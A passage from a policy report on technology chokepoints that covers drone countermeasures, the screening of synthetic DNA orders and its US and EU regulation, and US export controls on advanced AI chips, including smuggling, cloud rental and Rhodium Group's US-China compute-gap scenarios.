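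Other countries have also started to reduce their dependence, which is the feedback loop Fishman describes. In August 2026 the United States imposed tariffs on imported drones and components, citing excessive reliance on Chinese manufacturers (DLA Piper, 2026). Turkey has already benefited from relying less on foreign suppliers, which Shephard's *Akinci* gives as one reason for Baykar's export success. China's leverage over drone parts may therefore also be temporary.

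Governments are spending more on stopping drones in flight. *Proliferation and use of missiles and armed uncrewed aerial vehicles*, from SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies the arms trade, describes plans for layered "drone walls" and a race to build countermeasures. No binding treaty deals specifically with armed drones. SIPRI also observes that better guidance and engines are making one-way drones more like short-range missiles, the weapons the 1987 regime was written for.

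Air defences have made the aircraft that the regime restricted less useful. Ukraine used its TB2s heavily in the first months of the Russian invasion, but observers have seen little of them since August 2022, and at least eight have crashed or been shot down. When American senators urged Washington to send Reapers, US officials and Ukrainian pilots replied that Russia would shoot them down.

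## DNA synthesis: screening orders before the machines spread

Unlike a supplier of drone motors, a company that makes DNA to order can often tell what a customer will build with its product, because the customer has to send the exact sequence. So although hundreds of companies sell synthetic DNA and the price of a gene has fallen more than a thousandfold since 1999, governments can still exercise some control by asking sellers to check each order before filling it. Many American companies have done this voluntarily for about twenty years. The first federal rule with outside verification and clear penalties dates from November 2026 and will not be fully in force until October 2027.

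### From a computer file to a molecule

DNA carries genetic instructions in a long chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases. DNA synthesis means building such a chain chemically from a sequence in a computer file, without a natural sample to copy. Machines make short strands, called oligonucleotides, and companies join these into genes of hundreds or thousands of bases. Researchers use this DNA to develop products such as vaccines and medicines.

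Like encryption code, a DNA sequence is easy to copy and share, but it does nothing until someone makes the molecule. Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes this step as the key chokepoint for intercepting misuse.

Synthetic DNA is an odd chokepoint because it has many suppliers and many buyers, and the National Academies panel thought an item controllable only if it had few of both. But a DNA company has to read each sequence to make it, so it knows what was ordered before it ships anything. Inspectors who visited exported supercomputers could rarely tell what the machines were calculating.

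Controls cannot work by rationing, though. Carlson (2022) notes that one copy of a DNA sequence is in principle enough to produce billions of objects. In the model's terms, the requirement R may be a single order, so even a small uncontrolled supply is enough. The window then depends on whether a would-be misuser can, without attracting attention, find a seller who does not screen orders, and on whether he has the skill to use what arrives.

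### Three prices that fell at different speeds

The table's prices come from Carlson's series, and the last column is calculated from them. His early figures are approximate because he collected them largely by telephoning people in the field.

| What the buyer pays for | Early price per base | Later price per base | Average time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short strands | $0.75 (1995) | $0.05 (2017) | 5.6 years |
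| Assembled genes | $25 (1999) | $0.02 (2017) | 21 months |
| Reading existing DNA | $1 (1995) | $0.0000016 (2014) | 12 months |

A gene of 1,000 bases therefore cost about $25,000 in 1999 and $20 in 2017. Reading DNA became cheaper much faster, by a factor of about 600,000 in nineteen years. (Carlson's series shows another thousandfold drop in 2015, which looks like a change of method.)

By 2016 a base in a finished gene cost less than a base in a short strand, even though companies build genes out of short strands. Companies used to make the strands one at a time in columns but can now make them in tiny volumes on arrays, which probably explains the difference. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (synthesis.cc, 2025), an update of Carlson's series, gives a range of $0.00001 to $0.001 per base for strands made on arrays, though it describes the data as hard to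 pin down.

These are prices, and Carlson writes that many companies sold DNA for less than it cost them to make. He adds that most companies that once offered the service no longer exist. He does not think the curve reflects a law of nature, and he expects prices to rise occasionally when companies can no longer afford the losses or have fewer competitors.

Low prices also make screening harder to pay for, because the cost of having experts review suspicious orders has not fallen with the price of DNA. When the US health department asked for comments in 2020, respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short strands.

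### How a company checks an order

Screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of genetic material from dangerous pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, a human expert decides whether to accept the order, refuse it or ask more about the customer. Many matches are false alarms, and many genuine ones come from scientists with good reasons for ordering, such as vaccine researchers.

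The company also confirms the customer's identity and institution, checks government lists of barred buyers for the customer's name, and asks what a sensitive order is for. If doubts remain, an American company can contact the FBI.

Two free tools have lowered the cost of screening. SecureDNA, a project that began at MIT, compares orders with its database in encrypted form, so customers keep their designs secret and nobody can use the database as a guide to dangerous sequences. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), in Geneva, offers open-source screening software.

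### Two decades of voluntary rules

In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook, New York, published the synthesis of a working poliovirus. One of them, Eckard Wimmer, said they meant it as a warning that terrorists could make biological weapons without first obtaining a natural sample. A few companies were already screening orders, but many still were not in 2006, when a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a short fragment of smallpox DNA to a house in London.

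*The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the industry's motives as partly defensive. A 2004 law had made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without permission, but defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the strain used in the vaccine. Companies wanted sensible rules before an accident or an attack led to more laws like it.

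DNA synthesis companies first had to agree on how to screen orders. In 2009 a group of German firms was finishing a code of conduct that required human experts to examine suspicious matches. Two of the largest manufacturers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check against a continually updated list of worrying sequences. Critics said it would catch less, and the two companies withdrew the proposal within months. That November five firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promised to screen sequences and customers, have experts review matches and keep records for eight years.

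The US health department issued similar guidance in 2010. It was voluntary and covered only double-stranded DNA, the form in which companies usually sell genes. A review five years later found that most companies complied. But the technology kept improving, and in 2018 Canadian researchers published the synthesis of horsepox, a much larger virus than polio that experts had thought infeasible to make. Officials began revising the guidance that year, let the work lapse and resumed it in 2020. The new version, issued in October 2023, also covered RNA, shorter sequences and the makers of synthesis machines.

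The White House turned the guidance into a condition of funding in 2024. From 26 April 2025, scientists with federal money were to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that declared they followed its framework. On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an order that withdrew the framework and gave officials 90 days to replace it. They missed that deadline by fifteen months. Epstein and colleagues found that, in the meantime, researchers were confused about which rules applied, if any.

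In December 2006, a federal advisory board recommended making research money conditional on buying from compliant sellers. If the current timetable holds, the rule will take full effect almost 21 years later. The price of a base in an assembled gene fell from a dollar in 2006 to two cents by 2017.

### What is binding at the end of 2026

The replacement policy, issued on 5 November 2026, applies to anyone who receives federal money for life-science research. Such buyers will have to get synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from suppliers on a government list. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) sets out what a supplier must do to qualify:

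- send every order of 50 or more bases to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- verify its customers;
- report flagged orders to the authorities;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The 2024 framework had relied on companies' own declarations. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* adds that a researcher can lose federal funding for up to five years for a violation, which can also count against the whole institution.

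The policy does not require a company to screen orders if it sells only to private customers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Other laws require everyone to get government permission before possessing or exporting the genetic material of certain listed pathogens. These laws make a careless seller liable for some sales but do not require it to screen its other orders.

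| Place | Measure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Controls on genetic material of listed pathogens | In force for everyone |
| United States | Purchasing policy of November 2026 | Phasing in until October 2027, for federally funded buyers |
| California | 2022 law on purchasing by state universities | In force |
| United States | Senate and House bills on wider screening | Not passed |
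| United Kingdom | Screening guidance of October 2024 | Voluntary |
| European Union | Proposed Biotech Act | Under negotiation, adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Gene Technology Bill | Stalled |

In January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. According to the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in favour of the bill, it would require every company that sells to American customers to screen orders and undergo audits. NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill with a House bill early in the next session. A separate House proposal would support only voluntary standards.

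The European proposal would go further than current American policy because it would cover all companies that make or sell synthetic DNA in the EU and allow fines of up to 5 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. It is still some way from becoming law. Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports that health ministers held their first debate on it only on 16 June 2026.

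### Sellers who do not check

*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) uses IBBIS data on more than 700 known suppliers worldwide and finds public evidence of screening at only 69. More companies probably screen without advertising it, and the count doesn't measure their share of sales. China, for example, has no national rules, but some of its largest manufacturers belong to the consortium.

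Zakaria and colleagues blame the gap in screening mostly on cost and missing laws, and find little active opposition to screening. A company that skips the checks can charge less and deliver sooner, so responsible companies have an interest in closing the gap. In June 2026, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress for mandatory screening (FAI, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026).

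The United States could influence foreign companies through its purchases, which Mehta and Hopkins put at 30 to 40 percent of the world total. They think a rule for everyone who sells to American buyers could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would be a large gain in coverage, but it would leave out the other half of the market. The screening also has to be good, and audits have found that it varies from company to company and sometimes misses orders it should catch.

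### Machines on the laboratory bench

A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself, so no outside company sees the sequence. If such machines could make whole genes cheaply, screening orders at synthesis companies would become much less effective.

Any date for that is a guess, because there is little public evidence. The 2025 update of Carlson's series finds no new performance figures for synthesis instruments since 2008. Carlson also suggests that the machines might spread slowly because a laboratory needs no more synthesis for a product once it has the sequence it wants, which makes stand-alone instruments hard to sell. The falling price of mail-order DNA has probably helped to preserve the chokepoint by giving laboratories even less reason to buy a machine.

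Under the November policy, a new synthesizer will have to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This is stricter than the 2024 framework, which covered only the sale. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about the many machines already in laboratories. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins but does not require it.

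### Sequences that resemble nothing on the list

Most screening checks whether an order resembles a known threat. AI design tools can now propose proteins that may work like natural ones but have different sequences, so the DNA that encodes them may match nothing in a database. In October 2025 a team that included Microsoft and two large DNA manufacturers showed that some screening tools missed such designs. The team also helped develop a software patch, and in a second test the updated tools flagged all but 3 percent.

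The patch suggests that defenders can keep up for a while, but it does not solve the underlying problem of judging danger from a sequence. A National Academies study concluded in 2010 that nobody could predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. Screeners have since begun to consider what a sequence does as well as where it comes from, but flagging too readily brings back the false alarms that made screening expensive.

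NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that watermarks AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. A DNA company could use the watermark to learn where a design came from, but only if the tool that generated the design adds one.

### Whether skill is the harder limit

Some specialists think the attention to DNA orders is misplaced. They argue that obtaining the DNA is only the first step of a complicated process, that much of the rest depends on tacit knowledge novices lack, and that there are other ways to obtain a pathogen. Gronvall, who supports screening, similarly said of the November policy that researchers have many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch.

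Epstein and colleagues describe three views of screening. The first is that new rules are largely for show, because universities and funding agencies already supervise the laboratories that do this work. The second is that screening is useful mainly to protect the industry, since a company that has followed a common standard is less exposed if something goes wrong. People who hold the third view fear a man-made pandemic and want every order checked, partly because AI models may give novices some of the expertise they lack.

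Kemp could test his belief about centrifuges against twenty national programmes. There is no comparable set of cases for synthetic DNA, so the three schools differ largely in their assumptions about who might misuse it. The claim that existing supervision is enough looks weakest, because that supervision does not cover people outside supervised institutions. The argument that misuse takes skill is stronger, but this barrier may not last. Epstein and colleagues expect more people to acquire the skills as the biotechnology industry grows, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that technical barriers are falling faster than governance can adapt.

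Even if skill is the main obstacle today, screening can still stop someone who has the laboratory skills, at least for a time, by keeping them from getting the DNA. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes the new policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would hinder skilled individuals acting alone.

### Keeping the window open

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets four targets for 2030 for Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity organisation. More than 80 percent of suppliers and machine makers should screen both orders and customers, and 90 percent of suppliers should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Legitimate customers should still get DNA cheaply and easily. A would-be attacker should not be able to work out which companies might let an order through.

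The first target is ambitious. By IBBIS's public count, about 490 more companies would have to start screening in roughly three years to meet it. Even then, about 140 would not screen, and a buyer would need to find only one of them. That explains the target on secrecy. Secrecy makes the search riskier, because a buyer who tries the wrong company could be reported to the police.

The target for easy access protects the screening system as well as the customers. If screening becomes slow or costly, honest laboratories will have more reason to use unscreened suppliers or buy their own machines, and the companies that screen will see fewer of the orders. Zakaria and colleagues therefore advise governments to begin with basic, subsidised checks where there are none, and to ask for more advanced ones later.

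In the United States, screening depends heavily on NIST, which has to write the standards, test the screeners and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. The policy makes those duties subject to available funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts the money is assured. A later president could also revise the policy without congressional approval. The rules for benchtop machines are the most urgent part, because a machine sold today without a built-in check can stay in use for years after the rules take effect.

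## Advanced AI chips: how long the hardware lead can last

Governments can ration AI chips, unlike synthetic DNA, because developers train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips at once. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number at about 25,000 for GPT-4 and cites forecasts of millions by 2030. A government can therefore lose many chips to smugglers and still keep a rival short of them. The United States has tried to keep China short of chips since October 2022. Its real concern is compute, the computing work that the chips do, and its latest rule extends to that work in data centres in other countries.

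### Where the supply chain narrows

An AI chip has two main parts. The logic die, a small rectangle of silicon, does the arithmetic. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies beside it, delivers data fast enough to keep it busy. Making and using the chip requires designers, foundries, lithography firms, memory makers and companies that link the finished chips into clusters.

Nvidia, an American company, leads in chip design, and Huawei is its main Chinese rival. According to a September 2026 comparison by the research group Epoch AI, Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, does about half the arithmetic of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and about a seventh of Nvidia's current B300. Huawei's software is also years behind. When DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete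 a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia.

Nvidia designs its chips but relies on foundries to make them. TSMC of Taiwan fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre of silicon for Nvidia's newest generation, while SMIC, China's leading foundry, fits 113 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold advantage through 2030.

Much of the difference comes from lithography, the step that prints circuit patterns on silicon with light. The finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines, which China cannot buy. SMIC uses older equipment and prints the same layer several times, which is slower and costs more. Larger dies are also more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI calculates that a process that yields 70 percent good dies for a small phone chip would yield only 12 percent for the largest AI dies. This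 is probably why Huawei built the 950 from two dies of about 400 square millimetres, where the previous model had two of about 665. Epoch AI does not expect China to have its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030.

Nvidia gets its high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron. CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, is only beginning to produce HBM in quantity, and Epoch AI considers the HBM shortage the tightest limit on Huawei's output in 2026.

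Huawei competes best at the last stage, the cluster. It already sells a system that links 384 chips with very fast connections, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and plans one of 8,192 by the end of 2026. Distant chips in the larger system will share crowded links, so its performance will depend heavily on software. Buildings and electricity are less scarce than chips. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, little more than twice as much.

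The cluster is the layer closest to becoming a commodity, because customers can rent time on one instead of owning it. Cloud companies in many countries rent out Nvidia chips by the hour. Their services are much alike, and customers can use them from anywhere with an internet connection.

Advanced AI chips are partway to becoming commodities. Nvidia's chips arguably meet three of the National Academies subpanel's conditions for a commodity. The company will ship about 5.9 million in 2026, each fits easily in a suitcase, and the B300's price of roughly $40,000 is below the subpanel's limit after adjusting for inflation. But China is the only country outside the American-led group that makes a serious substitute, so the chips are easy to carry across a border but hard to replace. EUV machines are far from being commodities, because only one company makes them and it sells to a few customers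 it knows well.

### The rules, and chips made to fit them

The first rule, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment for making them. It took effect almost at once. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Bureau of Industry and Security published a year later, explains that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment and parts.

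The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its arithmetic performance and the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia reduced the data speed and kept the arithmetic performance. The resulting chips, the A800 and H800, were legal to sell to China and nearly as useful for training. In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on data speed and relied instead on total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. MTOPS had made a similar adjustment. The bureau also set a limit on performance per unit of chip area and extended the controls to more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg, dates the change to 17 November 2023. The redesign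 had allowed about a year of nearly unrestricted sales.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15 percent of the H100's computing power but faster memory. That made it weak for training models but good at running finished ones, where memory speed often limits performance. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence to export the H20 to China. In July the administration said it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of the revenue from those sales.

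Each redesign relied on something the formula left out, but a tighter formula could stop the sales. Since 2025, policy has changed more than engineering has. In January 2026, the US government moved the H200, which has more than six times the H20's arithmetic performance, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review for exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* applies to the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips, provided they were already on sale in the United States.

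The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million H200s would have more than three times the computing power of all the chips Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A Chinese company with a licence would not need a redesigned chip.

### From shipments to rented compute

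In January 2025, the Biden administration tried to build a worldwide system of export controls with its AI diffusion rule. According to Sandler, Travis and Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule aimed to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving trusted countries and companies access to large clusters. It would have sorted countries into tiers and added controls on some model weights. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A companion measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), survived. It directs foundries to check who is ordering advanced chips.

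Without the diffusion rule, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a country such as Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, written in May 2026, found no limit on how much a customer could rent and no public figure for how much Chinese customers were renting.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security moved to close this route on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will supply a "significant volume" of compute to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers these companies' foreign subsidiaries. Officials will consider applications case by case.

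Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP (total processing performance). An H100 counts for about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, a tiny fraction of a frontier cluster. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that are linked and work as one, so a Chinese customer could in principle rent smaller amounts from many unconnected providers. Like earlier clusters of permitted computers, these scattered chips would suit some jobs but not training one large model.

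The rule deals with other ways around the old controls:

- A data-centre owner who starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips needs a licence too.
- Centres that already serve them must get one by mid-February 2027 or face future export restrictions.
- All shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence, unless they go to American-owned companies and the exporter reports them.
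- Foundries have fewer ways to show that a chip designed in a restricted country falls outside the controls.

Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt from the data-centre provision. The rule also formally repeals most of the diffusion rule.

Policing data centres is more practical than policing chips. A smuggler can hide a server, but a building that draws a hundred megawatts has a known owner, a power contract and cooling towers visible in satellite images. The owner knows, or can find out, who its customers are. The largest gap is inside the United States. Chinese companies may legally build data centres there and use them from abroad, as Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags*, an analysis from the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis.

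### How many chips get through

Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China, but they do not give a number of chips. An H100 and its share of a server draw about 1.3 kilowatts, while newer Nvidia systems do the same arithmetic with a little over half as much power. At those rates, 1.5 gigawatts would run the equivalent of one to two million H100s, probably more than Huawei's whole output for 2026.

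Some of the evidence comes from trade statistics. China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records leaving for China. The main innocent explanation is that China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was first shipped, so a Taiwanese server sold through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. The gap shows that servers reach China through other countries, but not whether they contain advanced AI chips, because the customs category also includes ordinary servers.

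Servers reaching China through Indonesia and Malaysia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, a price typical of AI machines. These averages support the claim that much of the trade is in AI servers, but the exact share is uncertain. Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade visible in these statistics will be worth $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server, that is about 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight. They also believe that re-exports from the United States are the largest source, but their published data offer less support for this.

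The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it can be to act on such evidence. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study of American technology controls, officials were investigating whether Megaspeed supplied American compute to Chinese customers. Press reports said the Commerce Department had paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the export-control bureau. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* carries a headline linking ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive to more than $7 billion in Nvidia chip sales to China.

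On 23 November, after those ties became public, the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms on its Entity List, which names buyers that need a licence. By then a large volume of chips had been sold.

The November rule has had quick effects, as cutting off data-centre owners who rent out chips can be faster than catching smugglers. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre owners with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips.

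### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. To compare chips of different strength, it converts them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. Huawei's output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million.

More than a third of Huawei's chips also depend on foreign memory. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates. The figures for smuggled memory are the most speculative.

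| Memory in the chip | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory in the last months of 2024, before the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) restricted it. They had warning that the restriction was coming, which officials had avoided giving in 2022. Huawei had also obtained about $500 million of silicon wafers from TSMC through another company, Sophgo. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out during 2026, so the 2024 controls are only now taking full effect.

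If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. But Chinese memory production is growing fast. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers can give Huawei in 2026, but will have only 11 times as much in 2028. If that rate held, the memory gap would close by about 2031. From 2026 to 2028, however, Nvidia's advantage in arithmetic per unit of memory will grow from about threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two gives a total gap of roughly 200-fold in 2026 and 100-fold in 2028. If that gap kept halving every two years, it would close around 2041.

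Epoch AI also modeled a scenario much more optimistic for China, with an eighteenfold rise in silicon wafers for HBM by the end of 2030. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Nvidia would make about seven times as many even if its output stopped growing in 2028.

Huawei has changed its designs to get around what it cannot buy, for example by using slower memory in half of its 2026 chips. For 2030 it plans to stack one layer of logic on another to fit in more transistors without EUV. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining the layers. China's share of sales at Besi, the leading maker of one such tool, rose from 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent by the fourth quarter. But stacks of large AI dies are much harder to cool and power than stacks of phone chips, and Nvidia plans to stack its own, denser logic in 2028. Somala and Bye (2026),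 in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, report that Huawei has already brought some of its planned chips forward, so these dates could move.

Satellite images give a separate check on the estimates. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted the cooling units on its roofs, worked out how much power the buildings could use and inferred which chips would fill them. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, an eighth of what Colossus 2 has today.

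Colossus 2, today's largest cluster, has roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, equivalent to about 690,000 H100s, and its output for the rest of the year will take the total past Colossus 2. Those chips are scattered among many owners, but the Chinese government could probably match Colossus 2 by 2028 if it directed new production to one site. At Horinger's efficiency, that cluster would need about 2.4 gigawatts, a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. The controls are therefore close to failing against a fixed target of that size, but they can still work against a frontier target because American companies keep building larger clusters.

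Other countries cannot yet buy AI chips from Huawei either, because it has postponed selling them abroad, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026). Chinese chips fall short on both quantity and quality under the Commerce Department's test of foreign availability.

### Rhodium's scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group compares all the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese firms can use, including chips they have imported, smuggled or rented. The gap it finds is therefore much smaller than the 25-fold difference between Nvidia's and Huawei's output in a single year.

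In the strict scenario, Washington enforces the new rental rule, stops smuggling and withdraws the licences for H200s. In the transactional scenario, Chinese customers may rent American compute, but only through large American cloud companies. Chinese chip production grows slowly in one version of each scenario and fast in the other.

| Policy | Chinese production | American lead in 2027 | American lead in 2030 |
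|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Slow growth | 12 times | 17 times |
| Strict | Fast growth | 12 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | Slow growth | 7 times | 5 times |
| Transactional | Fast growth | 7 times | 3 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the American lead in compute in 2027, from six times to twelve. If American compute is the same in both cases, then about half the compute Chinese firms would have in 2027 without strict enforcement comes through routes the US government could close. By 2030 the lead depends just as much on how fast Chinese chip production grows. Under the strict policy, fast growth cuts the lead from 17 times to 5. A transactional policy would also leave the lead at 5 times if Chinese production grew slowly.

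Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a "muddled path" between the two policies, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. The government's actions in November fit that forecast. It issued the rental rule but postponed another control until January 2027 (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). That control would have extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. Rhodium also considers ending smuggling and unregulated rental a condition of either policy, so an administration that stopped neither would do worse than the table suggests.

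### Whether controls speed self-reliance

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter export controls push China to build its own chip industry sooner and waste the chance to keep it dependent on American compute. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, and many others want strict controls because they think the American lead will matter most during a limited period, as AI systems take over more of the work of building their successors. Both companies have a commercial interest, since Nvidia loses sales when the rules tighten and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

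There is evidence that China is adapting. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim's technical plausibility as a question to investigate. According to Epoch AI, scarcity could help Huawei improve its software, because developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to work on Huawei's Ascend chips and expose faults that Huawei can then fix. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times report that Huawei is now central to China's AI effort.

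Other evidence for Huang's view is weaker. In August 2025, Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reported a Huawei executive's claim that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American restrictions. It also reported that Nvidia had sold no H20s in China that quarter. But Washington required a licence for the H20 at the time, so the lack of sales does not show that Chinese buyers no longer wanted it. Later output figures also contradict the executive's claim. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that, for at least the next few years, Chinese developers will keep choosing Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

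Huang's argument assumes that Huawei will make more chips if it has more customers. But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, because the supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits its output. Banning another Nvidia chip cannot do much to raise that output until Chinese factories make more HBM. For the same reason, selling H200s to China would probably not slow Huawei down soon. Rhodium adds that Beijing is trying to give up American chips anyway. Huang's case is stronger over a longer period, because assured demand helps Chinese companies pay for new factories, and Chinese memory makers have had a protected market since the ban on foreign HBM. Gallagher and colleagues found the same response to earlier controls on other technologies.

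Even if Huang is right that strict controls speed up Chinese chip production, Rhodium's figures do not favour his transactional policy before 2030. If Chinese production grows fast under strict controls and slowly under a transactional policy, the American lead in 2027 is twelvefold under strict controls and sevenfold under the transactional policy. By 2030 it is fivefold in both cases. Any advantage of his policy would have to come after 2030, or from the revenue and leverage that Chinese dependence brings. Leverage has value only if Washington is willing to use it, and each use would give China another reason to build its own supply.

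Some advocates of controls also overstate their case. The Council on Foreign Relations writes that even a hundredfold rise in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. That is roughly consistent with Epoch AI's estimate if only chips with Chinese HBM are counted, since those amount to about a two-hundredth of Nvidia's output. But it is not consistent with Huawei's total, which is nearly 4 percent of Nvidia's output when the stockpiles and the slower memory are included.

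Even if the hardware lead lasts, it may not keep American AI models better for long. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, despite the difference in hardware. RAND still valued the hardware lead because a country with more chips can run AI for far more people and businesses. If RAND is right, chip controls may do more to limit how widely China uses AI than how good its best model is.

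### A date for this window

No study specifies how large a lead has to be to matter, but a threefold lead is a reasonable minimum. American compute is divided among several competing developers, so a Chinese government that put most of its country's compute behind one project could then match most of them individually.

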